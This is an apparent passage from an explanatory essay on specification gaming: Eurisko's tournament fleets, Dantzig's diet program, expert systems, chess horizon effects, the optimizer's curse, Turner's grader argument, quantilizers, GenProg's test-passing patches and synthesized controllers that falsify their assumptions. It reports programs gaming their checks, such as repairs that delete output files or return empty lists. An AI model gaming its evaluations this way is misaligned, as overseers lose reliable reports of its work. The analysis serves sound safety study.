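The tournament directors were unhappy that such an odd fleet had won and changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, they banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the event, which would not have been enough time for a search as long as Eurisko's first.

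But Eurisko had kept what it learned. One of its general rules was that the best choice in this game was nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. The 1981 ships, for example, had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum. Using this rule, the program quickly designed a ship with practically no defence, which Lenat says had a key role in the new fleet. Most of the fleet's ships were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the year before. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had in 1981, but it won, and its opponent in the final again resigned without firing.

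Many retellings add that Eurisko won in 1982 by sinking its own damaged ships. The source is Gladwell's *New Yorker* article *How David Beats Goliath* (2009). Lenat told Gladwell that the new rules took account of a fleet's agility, and that any damaged ship would sink itself to restore the fleet's agility. This would make sense if the rules used the ships' average agility. If nine ships have an agility of 6 and damage reduces a tenth ship's to 1, the average is 5.5, and sinking the damaged ship raises it to 6.

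The story could be true, but the evidence for it is weak. Neither Lenat's 1983 paper nor Johnson's article mentions it, though both describe the 1982 win. A player in the forum thread with Pete points out that the published rules had no provision for scuttling ships, so scuttling would have needed a special tournament rule or a referee's decision. Pete could not find a list of the 1982 ships, but the Stanford files that White_Flame found include Traveller material that might settle the question.

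Other details in Gladwell conflict with the 1983 paper. He quotes Lenat as saying that the 1981 ships had "absolutely no defense", but they were heavily armoured. Lenat may have been mixing up the two fleets after 27 years. The article also says that Eurisko ran for ten hours a night on a hundred computers for about a month, or around 30,000 hours of computing, compared with 1,300 in the paper. It also says that Lenat didn't steer the program at all.

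The story that the organizers threatened to end the tournament is older and better supported. In 1984, Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had said they would discontinue the tournament if he entered and won in 1983. In the 2009 version, they said they would end it if he entered at all. Both accounts come from Lenat, and neither article quotes an organizer. In his 1983 paper, Lenat looks forward to competing again under that year's rules, so the organizers probably made the threat after he wrote it.

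### Dantzig's diet

The tournament directors changed their rules once a year, while George Dantzig, who developed the standard method for solving linear programs, spent several days in the early 1950s changing the rules for his diet after every run.

Dantzig had already used his method on a diet. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had tried to find the cheapest way to meet nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods. Two years later, nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to solve the same problem exactly. The answer was $39.69 a year, only 24 cents less than Stigler's estimate. Stigler had warned that nobody recommended such diets, because they ignored taste and variety.

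Dantzig wanted one he could actually eat. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) reproduces his account from a 1990 essay, "The Diet Problem". His doctor had told him to lose weight, and since the trouble with dieting is hunger, he decided to maximize the feeling of being full. As a measure of fullness he used the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. If *x* is the amount of each food, *w* its weight per unit, *h* the weight of the water in that unit and *c* its calories, the problem was roughly:

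maximize Σ (w − h)x, subject to Σ cx ≤ 1,500 and enough of every nutrient

Dantzig ran this on an IBM 701 with data on more than 500 foods, and told his wife Anne to cook whatever the computer chose. The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so all its weight counted as filling. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

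The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements had minimums but no maximum for salt. When he asked his doctor why, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three cubes a day. Dantzig said this was how upper bounds on individual variables came into linear programming.

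The computer's next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig limited the bran, and the menu after that was almost the same but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead, apparently because the two had similar nutrients. Each limit applied to only one food, so a similar food could replace it.

Dantzig's numbers are less reliable than the sequence of events. In *George Dantzig*, an interview with Lustig, he remembered a couple of gallons of vinegar and a limit of two cubes. The smaller amount of vinegar is more likely, because a gallon contains very roughly 500 to 700 calories and the calorie limit would have allowed two or three gallons, unless the data was wrong about calories too. Either amount would have been a correct solution to the problem he gave the computer.

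### Whose goal the rules describe

The vinegar and the crew of 101 both came from searches that exploited gaps between the written rules and common sense. Dantzig had to throw his answer away because the rules were a stand-in for what he wanted, a diet that would keep him full and healthy. Lenat could use his because the rules were the task. He wrote that his goal was "to win the tournament, not break new ground in real warfare". Winning by a loophole met that goal, so the fleet was not specification gaming.

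The organizers, however, wanted the rules to produce an enjoyable contest between believable fleets. Judged by that goal, the same 96 ships satisfied the rules but defeated their purpose. Players still disagree about what was fair. One player in the forum thread complains that Eurisko's ships relied on fuel tanks they could drop, and so broke the principle of the contest if not its written rules. Another quotes the tournament conditions, which required only that the squadron as a whole be able to jump a certain distance, and says that organizers who want more should write tighter rules. Pete accepts the main fleet as fair but thinks the unhittable ship went well beyond fair play.

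Exploiting the rules would matter much more if a navy had used the game to choose real ships. The crew trick would be worthless, because an explosion doesn't leave a round number of survivors. The preference for many cheap ships might partly carry over, since Lanchester's law was meant for real battles. A single design can therefore contain both a good idea and a loophole, and the search doesn't distinguish them because both raise the score. Lenat thought little of what Eurisko had found would apply to real naval design.

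Somebody has to sort the results using knowledge that is not in the rules. Anne did this for Dantzig. She got tired of the computer's menus after the molasses, told him they had some good ideas she could use, and put him on her own diet instead, on which he lost 22 pounds.

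## Why search seeks out the errors in a hand-written score

Many of the AI programs in practical use in the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, which applied fixed rules to one case at a time. Their rules contained many errors, as any large hand-written set does. But most of these systems did not search for the highest-scoring option, so an error did harm only when a case happened to trigger it.

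### Fixed rules: MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Each rule drew a conclusion from facts about the patient and usually attached a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

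X + Y(1 − X)

so that 0.4 and 0.5 made 0.7. It treated a conclusion as unknown unless its total was above 0.2.

MYCIN's first method for combining conflicting evidence was faulty. It added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, gives an example in which eight or nine rules bring the total in favour of a hypothesis to 0.999. A single rule against it, with a factor of 0.8, would leave 0.199, and MYCIN would drop the hypothesis. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions, and around 1977 the team adopted a new formula that gives about 0.99 for the same evidence. Until then, the harm depended on how often real patients had that combination of findings. MYCIN could not search for such patients, and no part of it scored higher when one turned up.

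Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for the same patients from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced ten of them. On average, they accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. In three cases, MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval. Each time it had prescribed penicillin alone, and the raters who disagreed mostly wanted two drugs. Ten cases is a small sample, but the program wasn't far below the experts.

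Two members of the project later reran these ten cases with cruder certainty factors. When they rounded every positive factor to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. The team explained that one drug often covers many organisms, that the chains of reasoning were short, and that a single rule often settled a conclusion. The rounding errors must also have done less harm because nothing selected for them. MYCIN ranked organisms by certainty, but only within a short list for a given patient. It didn't search thousands of patients for one whose errors were all in the same direction.

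XCON, originally called R1, worked out how to fit together the parts of each VAX computer ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott, who wrote the program, recalls that he expected it to propose arrangements and test them. But with enough rules, it could recognize the right next step and never had to go back. In a trial on 50 orders it made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. After factories began using it, staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and configurations that were actually correct.

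One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add necessary parts that were missing from orders, as happened in about a fifth of them. But the factories wanted to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. XCON's rules did not match what its users wanted, just as a written objective can fail to match the intended goal. The mismatch appeared on every incomplete order, so a factory manager complained about it within about six months.

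XCON grew from about 250 rules in April 1979 to about 850 at the end of 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) gave a total of 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, and reported that the program was becoming harder to change. Wright (1993) considered XCON's most serious drawback to be the work of keeping its rules current, consistent and valid.

A program can do some of this checking. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes one that checked the rules of ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer treatment. In the paper's example, the dose of one drug depended on three conditions with two relevant values each, which made eight combinations. The checker found two rules that duplicated each other, two that contradicted each other, and two combinations that no rule covered. Duplicate rules can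 do harm in a system like MYCIN because the same evidence counts twice. None of these faults does any harm until a patient has the combination of conditions it affects.

### Losses beyond the horizon

Chess programs of the same period did search. They could not follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they stopped at some depth and scored the positions there with an evaluation function. This was a hand-written formula that counted the pieces and added points for things like control of the centre. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, thought this combination of limited search and scoring had a basic flaw. He called it the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and worked through examples in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974).

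In one of them, a black pawn is attacking White's bishop at the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat one square, but another pawn will then advance and trap it. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost. Suppose a program playing White looks three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. At the end of each line, it also follows any captures until the position is quiet, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading.

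The program tries the retreat first. Black advances a pawn, White makes some third move, and the check for captures shows that Black will win the bishop. Next the program tries pushing a central pawn to attack Black's knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which is the third move, and the program checks for captures. It finds none that wins the bishop, and it does not consider the pawn advance that would trap the bishop because that move isn't a capture. It scores the line as the loss of a pawn, which is better than the loss of a bishop, and pushes the central pawn.

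Black takes the pawn, and the bishop is in as much danger as before. The program then finds it can trade a rook for one of Black's bishops, which uses up another two moves. By the usual values (a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5), it has given up three points and will still lose its own bishop. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

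The evaluation function counted the pieces correctly, and its scores were unreliable only in positions where a threat other than a capture was pending. The search led the game into those positions because the function ignored the threat and therefore scored them higher.

Berliner also described the opposite mistake, in which a program takes a small gain too early. In his example, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen, and two quiet bishop moves would guarantee the promotion. But a program that looks three moves ahead pushes the pawn immediately, because this wins a knight for the pawn within those moves. It then faces the difficult task of forcing checkmate with only a bishop and a knight.

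Looking further ahead helps but doesn't remove the problem. An earlier program by Richard Greenblatt extended its preferred line by two moves to check that the advantage lasted, which would catch the bishop mistake but not a slower threat. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of his 1983 magazine article, Friedel (2020) describes an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs of the time gave away four pawns, one after another, to delay losing the rook, and only drew. A modern program finds a forced checkmate in that position in a second or two.

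### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Around 1980 two researchers independently found that deeper minimax search can make decisions worse. Minimax, the usual method for choosing a move in a two-player game, scores the positions at the edge of the search and works backwards, assuming that each player will pick their best move. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Don Beal built a simple mathematical model of this process and was surprised to find that the values it passed back were slightly less trustworthy than the original scores. Nau (1980) described, in *Pathology on Game Trees*, an infinite class of games in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random.

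A toy game shows how this can happen. Every position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is, there are always two moves, and the evaluation function mislabels one position in ten at random. If both moves lose, a search one move deep still reports a win whenever it mislabels at least one of the resulting positions, which has a probability of

1 − 0.9² = 19%

The search misses the win 9% of the time if exactly one move wins, and only 1% of the time if both win. If the share of won positions is also the same at every depth, the overall error rate is 10% with no search, about 12% after looking one move ahead, 14% after two and 16% after three.

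This calculation treats neighbouring positions as unrelated, but in most real games they are related. A chess player who is a queen ahead is winning in nearly all the positions that reasonable moves lead to, so mislabelling one of them matters little. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the effect could disappear when Nau added strong dependence between neighbouring positions to a simulation. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) gives this dependence as the most common explanation of why, in practice, game programs play better the deeper they search.

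The effect also occurs outside artificial games. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, argue that any game both players can win should have some sections where deeper search does worse. They modified minimax to recognize these sections and search less there. *Thinking Too Much* found that deeper lookahead quite often produced worse steps in a single-player task, route-finding on maps from commercial computer games.

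### The optimizer's curse

In the toy game, errors spread because a player takes the move that looks best, and a bad move that looks good is more likely to be chosen than a good move that looks bad. The same effect occurs without an opponent. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse. Even if someone's estimates are right on average, their estimate for the option that looks best will tend to be too high.

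Suppose that each candidate has a true value V and that the written objective gives it a score S = V + ε, where the error ε is unrelated to V. Let both have a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking of 10 candidates scores about 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any score is real:

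average of V for a given S = S / 2

The highest-scoring of 10 candidates is therefore worth about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, the highest score is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6, and the candidate with that score is worth about 2.3.

The extra search was worthwhile, since the winner is worth twice as much, but the overestimate has also doubled, from about 1.1 to about 2.3. If the scores were less accurate, with errors that had a standard deviation of 3, the best of 1,000 would score about 10 and be worth only about 1.

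Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move less reliable estimates further. A score S whose error has variance σ² becomes S / (1 + σ²). A candidate that scores 5 with an error variance of 4 drops to 1, while one that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 drops only to 2 and should win. This works if people know roughly how large the errors are. If they misjudge the size of the errors for some group of candidates, a wide enough search will tend to pick its winner from that group.

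Assuming that errors follow a bell curve also understates the problem, because it makes very large errors practically impossible. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x², an error of 20 or more occurs about once in 400 candidates. A true value of even 10 occurs less than once in 10²², so a candidate that scores 20 is almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error.

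Mistakes in code and data are often like this, with most entries right and a few wildly wrong, like the vinegar in Dantzig's food data. As a simple version, suppose that true values follow a standard bell curve and the score is exactly right, except that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds somewhere between 100 and 1,000 points. The search keeps the highest score:

| Candidates searched | Chance that at least one triggers the bug | Average true value of the winner |
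|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

A designer who tested this score on 100 candidates would probably find nothing wrong with it, but a search through 10,000 would do no better than picking at random. By contrast, a fixed-rule system with a bug that affected one case in 1,000 would go wrong about that often however long it ran.

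### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. Writers now use "Goodhart's law" for the broader idea that a measure gets worse when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the option with the highest score also favors options whose scores contain large errors. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a score matches the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. For example, a slightly salty diet may be fine, but the diet Dantzig's computer produced included 200 bouillon cubes.

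In causal Goodhart, the measure is normally correlated with the goal, but raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. In Eurisko, a rule credited with many good conjectures had usually discovered them, but H59 didn't discover any conjectures by adding its name as a discoverer.

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent knows about the measure and exploits it. Friedel did this in 1983 to the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer. He had a lost position in which he could take a knight trapped in the corner. If he took it, the computer would win easily, so he moved his king away instead. The computer gave up a pawn to push the loss of the knight beyond the depth it could search, then gave up another, and the game ended in a draw.

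### Turner's argument against optimizing a grader

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that some proposed AI designs build in an adversary of this kind. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. The grader might be a model of human judgement or a formula that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce. An actor that aims only for a high rating isn't aiming for diamonds, so a plan that gets its rating through an error in the grader serves that aim at least as well as one that would produce the diamonds. Turner makes the same objection to a planner that considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest expected score.

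Unlike H59, the actor doesn't have to tamper with anything. Even if the grader is a fixed mathematical function that no plan could alter, a search can find the errors already in it.

Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, the son comes to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares only about choosing plans that she would rate highly, and he has a good model of how she rates them. At first both sons do well at school. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so the second son starts working a little less and spending more time there. As he gets cleverer, he finds bigger errors. Eventually he discovers that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilting his head at the right angle makes his model of her return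 a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

The first boy may make mistakes, but he isn't looking for plans that would fool his own judgement. Turner thinks people usually choose this way. Someone comparing three research projects may mark one down because of a bad mood, but the error is small and there are only three options. He also points out that a powerful enough planner would exploit a grader even for a simple goal, such as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values.

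This reverses the usual argument for hand-built AI. An engineer who writes down an explicit goal and builds a planner to find whatever scores highest on it creates the conditions in which the optimizer's curse is strongest. A system with learned values might do better if those values guide which plans it considers, instead of only scoring a vast number of them at the end.

Turner supports this with a thought experiment, which depends on the planner having a very wide choice of plans. Chess programs also search for moves that an evaluation function rates highly, and the best ones play far better than any human. But they can only choose legal moves, and the result of the game shows fairly soon whether the high scores were right. A planner acting in the wider world has many more ways to find plans that the grader wrongly rates highly, and people may not discover the error in time.

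The contrast with learned values is also less sharp than in the story. If a trained system generated a million plans and chose the one that best fit its values, those values would act as a score, with errors of their own. The first boy is safe largely because he considers few plans, and most of them are already sensible. Engineers could try to build a planner that works the same way.

### Better graders, less search and quantilizers

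One reply to Turner is to improve the grader. Berliner, for example, proposed that chess programs follow the same procedure at the horizon as in the main search, so that a threat couldn't disappear between the two. Judging a plan is also often easier than inventing one, so a grader might stay ahead of the actor, especially if engineers improved both together. Turner answers that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. These are one person's guesses, but the bug example suggests why improving the grader may not be enough. If the bug were ten times rarer, the search would be just as likely to find it after trying about ten times as many candidates.

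It may be easier to limit the search. A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, without looking for the highest. In the bug example, with a threshold of 2, about 23 of every 1,000 candidates pass because they are good and 1 passes because of the bug, so about 96% of those that pass are genuine. With a threshold of 5, fewer than one candidate in a million passes on merit, and nearly everything that passes has triggered the bug. Turner's worry about satisficing applies to thresholds this high, which an ambitious goal may require.

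In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful limit, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, ranked by score. With q = 1%, it picks from the best-scoring 1%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, which gives a guarantee:

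expected cost of the quantilizer's action ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a base action

This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms that nobody thought to write down. In the bug example with q = 1%, nine-tenths of the top group would be good candidates and the other tenth would have triggered the bug. A pick from this group would be worth about 2.4 on average, however many candidates there were, while the highest scorer among 10,000 was worth about 0.

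The choice of q matters a great deal. With q = 0.1% in the same example, every pick would have triggered the bug, and designers will rarely know how common such errors are. Turner also asks where the base distribution would come from. If hardly any of the possible plans were good, choosing uniformly among them would not work, because the top fraction might consist mostly of plans that fool the grader.

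Even with a suitable base distribution, the guarantee has a drawback, because the quantilizer can't often choose actions that are very rare in that distribution. A quantilizer based on the other players' fleets at the 1981 Traveller tournament would probably have entered about twenty large ships, as most of those players did, and would hardly ever have chosen Eurisko's fleet of 96.

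## Programs and controllers that meet their specification and miss its purpose

Dantzig's diet program and the chess programs Berliner studied ranked candidates by a score, so an error in the score could put a bad candidate above every good one. An engineer might try to avoid this by setting a pass-or-fail requirement instead, such as that a repaired program pass all its tests or that a controller come with a proof that it satisfies a logical formula. Among candidates that pass, an extreme one has no advantage. But if most of the candidates that pass are wrong, the search will usually return a wrong one.

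### Repairing software until the tests pass

GenProg, the program that produced a candidate repair that deleted its answer file, doesn't need a description of what the faulty software is for. It takes the source code and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the passing tests represent everything the software should keep doing.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe the procedure in *GenProg*. GenProg first records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only in the failing test gets a weight of 1, and one that also runs in a passing test gets a much smaller weight, such as 0.01. GenProg does not change any statement that the failing test never runs.

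GenProg then makes many altered copies of the software, mostly changing the statements with high weights. Each change deletes a statement, inserts another one after it, or swaps two statements. GenProg copies the statements it inserts from elsewhere in the same software instead of writing new code, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often remembered it in another. Copies that pass more tests are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and each child combines changes from two parents. When a copy passes every test, GenProg removes unnecessary changes and presents the rest as a patch.

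Le Goues and colleagues illustrate this with a small web server. Each request states its own length, and an attacker could crash or take control of the server by stating a negative length. A test might send such a request and check that the server is still running. The server would pass this test if it stopped processing requests, so the researchers add a test that fetches an ordinary web page. With both tests in place, GenProg found a length check elsewhere in the server's code and copied it to where it was needed.

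GenProg's early results looked good. Across 16 programs, an average of 77% of its runs produced a version that passed the tests. squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair* reports that a later, larger study repaired 55 of 105 bugs, at $8 each.

Some of GenProg's other repairs passed the tests without fixing the program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made it return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the tests limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none.

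Once the answer file was deleted, the test gave every candidate a perfect score, including those that had not touched the file. The researchers saw many perfect solutions appear at once, and found the cause only by inspecting the programs by hand.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) measured how often GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, produced wrong repairs. They applied the published patches, recompiled the software, and called a patch plausible if the software then gave the correct output for every test input. They then examined each plausible patch to see whether it had removed the defect.

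| System | Defects attempted | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had 414 patches for its 55 defects. Of these, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

The other 304 patches should not have passed. GenProg accepted them because many test scripts did not check the program's output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had ended with exit code 0, which usually signals success. Libtiff's own developers apparently wrote these scripts, which may have been good enough for people who also read the code.

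The script that ran the tests for PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test program ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch that damaged PHP could therefore damage the script testing it. If the script crashed, the test program counted this as a pass, because it discarded the part of the result that would have recorded the crash. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible. As in the H59 case, the component being evaluated could affect its own evaluation, although here it did so by breaking things at random.

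Qi and colleagues found a simpler reason why most of the plausible patches were wrong: 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting something or making a function stop early. In libtiff, a check against oversized numbers was going off when it shouldn't. The tests included one such case but none where the check was needed, so the patch removed it. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. A human programmer with the same tests would probably have kept the check, because they would know what it was for.

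Kali, a system built to test how much the evolutionary search was contributing, could only remove functionality, for instance by deleting a statement or forcing a condition to be always true. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three more elaborate systems.

They then checked whether stricter tests would help. They repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced those patches. GenProg returned 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to exclude these, it returned no patches.

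The stricter tests removed the false successes but didn't produce any real ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could seldom have reached a correct patch. Another system, which could make a wider range of changes, had correct patches within reach for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have reached only 3 of those. The tests also gave the search little guidance. Most of the defects came with a single failing test, so a partial repair that still failed it could score no better than the original software, which already passed all the others.

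Long and Martin Rinard, another member of the team, were developing competing repair systems, so they had some stake in the result. But they published a failing test that anyone can run for every patch they called wrong. The 105 defects were also a poor sample, since 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to the software, not bugs.

### Controllers that make their assumptions false

A logical formula can cover every possible run of a system, not just the inputs that somebody thought to test. Reactive synthesis computes a controller from such a formula. The engineer writes down what the controller must achieve, and a program searches for a strategy that achieves it whatever the environment does. Any strategy the program finds is proven to satisfy the formula and needs no testing against it.

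Very few controllers can succeed in every environment. A lift can't serve the fifth floor if somebody holds its doors open for ever. Engineers therefore write an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G for the controller, and ask for a strategy under which

A ⇒ G

holds in every run. This is meant to express "if the environment keeps its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". In logic, though, an implication is false only when A is true and G is false. A controller can satisfy it by making G true, or by making A false.

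*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows this with a robot in a six-cell maze. It shares the maze with an obstacle, which is really a second robot that the controller doesn't command.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left: a goal for the robot | Upper middle | Upper right: a goal for the obstacle |
| Lower left: a goal for the obstacle, which starts here | Lower middle | Lower right: a goal for the robot, which starts here |

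Walls divide the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so the only way between the two rows is through the middle column. The obstacle and the robot take turns to move by at most one cell, and they can't occupy the same cell. The robot has to visit both of its goals again and again, for ever. It could not do so if the obstacle sat in the middle column and never moved, so the engineer assumes that the obstacle also keeps visiting its own two goals. Writing □◇ for "infinitely often", a₁ and a₂ for the obstacle being at its goals, and g₁ and g₂ for the robot being at its goals, the specification is

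(□◇a₁ ∧ □◇a₂) ⇒ (□◇g₁ ∧ □◇g₂)

A sensible robot waits for the obstacle to go up through the middle and reach the upper right, then follows it up and turns left. It waits again on the way back. The robot and the obstacle can repeat this forever.

A widely used synthesis tool called slugs returned a different strategy. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the lower left cell and stays there. This makes the specification true by falsifying its assumption that the obstacle visits that cell infinitely often. The robot never visits the upper left cell. If the obstacle doesn't move at the start, the robot stops in the middle column and blocks it there.

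The tool's proof is correct because both strategies satisfy the formula, although the engineer had only one of them in mind. Majumdar and colleagues say that such tools regularly produce unintended strategies of this kind. The process involves no training and no score to maximize.

Requiring A and G both to hold is an obvious repair, but usually no controller could guarantee this because the robot can't force the obstacle to move. Cooperative synthesis looks for a strategy that enforces both and settles for weaker levels of cooperation if none exists. Obliging games require the controller to keep the environment's goals achievable while meeting its own guarantee, even if the environment breaks the assumption. This would be impossible in the maze, since the obstacle could stay in the passage. Assume-admissible synthesis assumes that the environment pursues its own goals sensibly, which is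 a stronger assumption than the maze needs.

Majumdar and colleagues keep the original implication and add a condition they call non-conflictingness. At every point in every run, the environment must still have some way of continuing that makes the assumption true. If L(f) is the set of infinite runs that can occur under strategy f, L(A) is the set in which the assumption holds, and pfx means all the finite beginnings of a set of runs, the condition is

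pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))

Once the robot has settled in the lower left, the obstacle can never return there, so this condition rules out the strategy. With the condition added, their algorithm returned the sensible strategy, and its computing time grew with problem size at the same rate as before.

An engineer could not have got the same effect by writing a better formula of the usual kind, because such formulas describe single runs. If the obstacle never returned to the lower left during a run, nobody can tell from that run alone whether the obstacle was blocked or just didn't go. The new condition distinguishes blocking from waiting because it covers what could have happened.

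The requirement does not cover everything an engineer might want. A robot that held up the obstacle for a thousand moves on every crossing would still satisfy it, because the obstacle would eventually get through.

### Passing because nothing happened

Model checking uses the same kind of formula on a design that somebody has already made. The checker explores every state the design can reach and reports whether the formula always holds. Suppose the formula is

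□(request ⇒ ◇grant)

which means that whenever a request arrives, a grant follows at some later time. If a wiring mistake prevents requests from ever arriving, the design passes. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and GenProg's empty list was one too, because a list with no numbers cannot have any out of order.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings.

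Their method of detection was to replace part of the formula with something that ought to make it fail. Replacing "◇grant" with "false" gives

□(request ⇒ false)

which can hold only if no request ever arrives. If the design passes this version as well, the grant played no part in the original result. If it fails, the checker can print the run that made it fail, which is a run containing a request. The engineer can look at that run to see what a genuine pass looks like.

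The 20% rate comes from one company's experience, not from a controlled study. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later softened the claim that vacuity always matters, noting in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a formula about a feature that the designers have switched off should pass vacuously. Some definitions of vacuity also take so long to check that an engineer may wait hours for a warning they don't need.

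The same test would have caught the maze robot. If "false" replaces the robot's guarantee, the specification is met only when the assumption about the obstacle is violated, which happens in every run under the strategy from slugs. But a strategy passes a vacuity test if the assumption holds in even one run. A robot that let the obstacle through after one particular opening move and blocked it after all the others would pass, but it would fail the stricter condition that Majumdar and colleagues proposed.

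Vacuity tests also can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote. A sorting program that always returned the list 1, 2, 3 would produce numbers in order, and not vacuously. To exclude it, the tests would have to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Every program that meets both conditions sorts. So a strict enough specification can capture a program's purpose when people can say completely what they want, as they can for sorting. For a program that processes web requests, they would have to write down everything the server is for.

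### Contradictory axioms

A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement from a set of axioms. Faulty axioms can make every statement provable. If they imply both P and not-P, then "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q, and Q follows from that because not-P rules out P.

Many provers find such contradictions easily because they assume the opposite of the statement they are supposed to prove and look for a contradiction. If the axioms already contradict each other, the prover can find that contradiction without using the statement, and it will report a proof.

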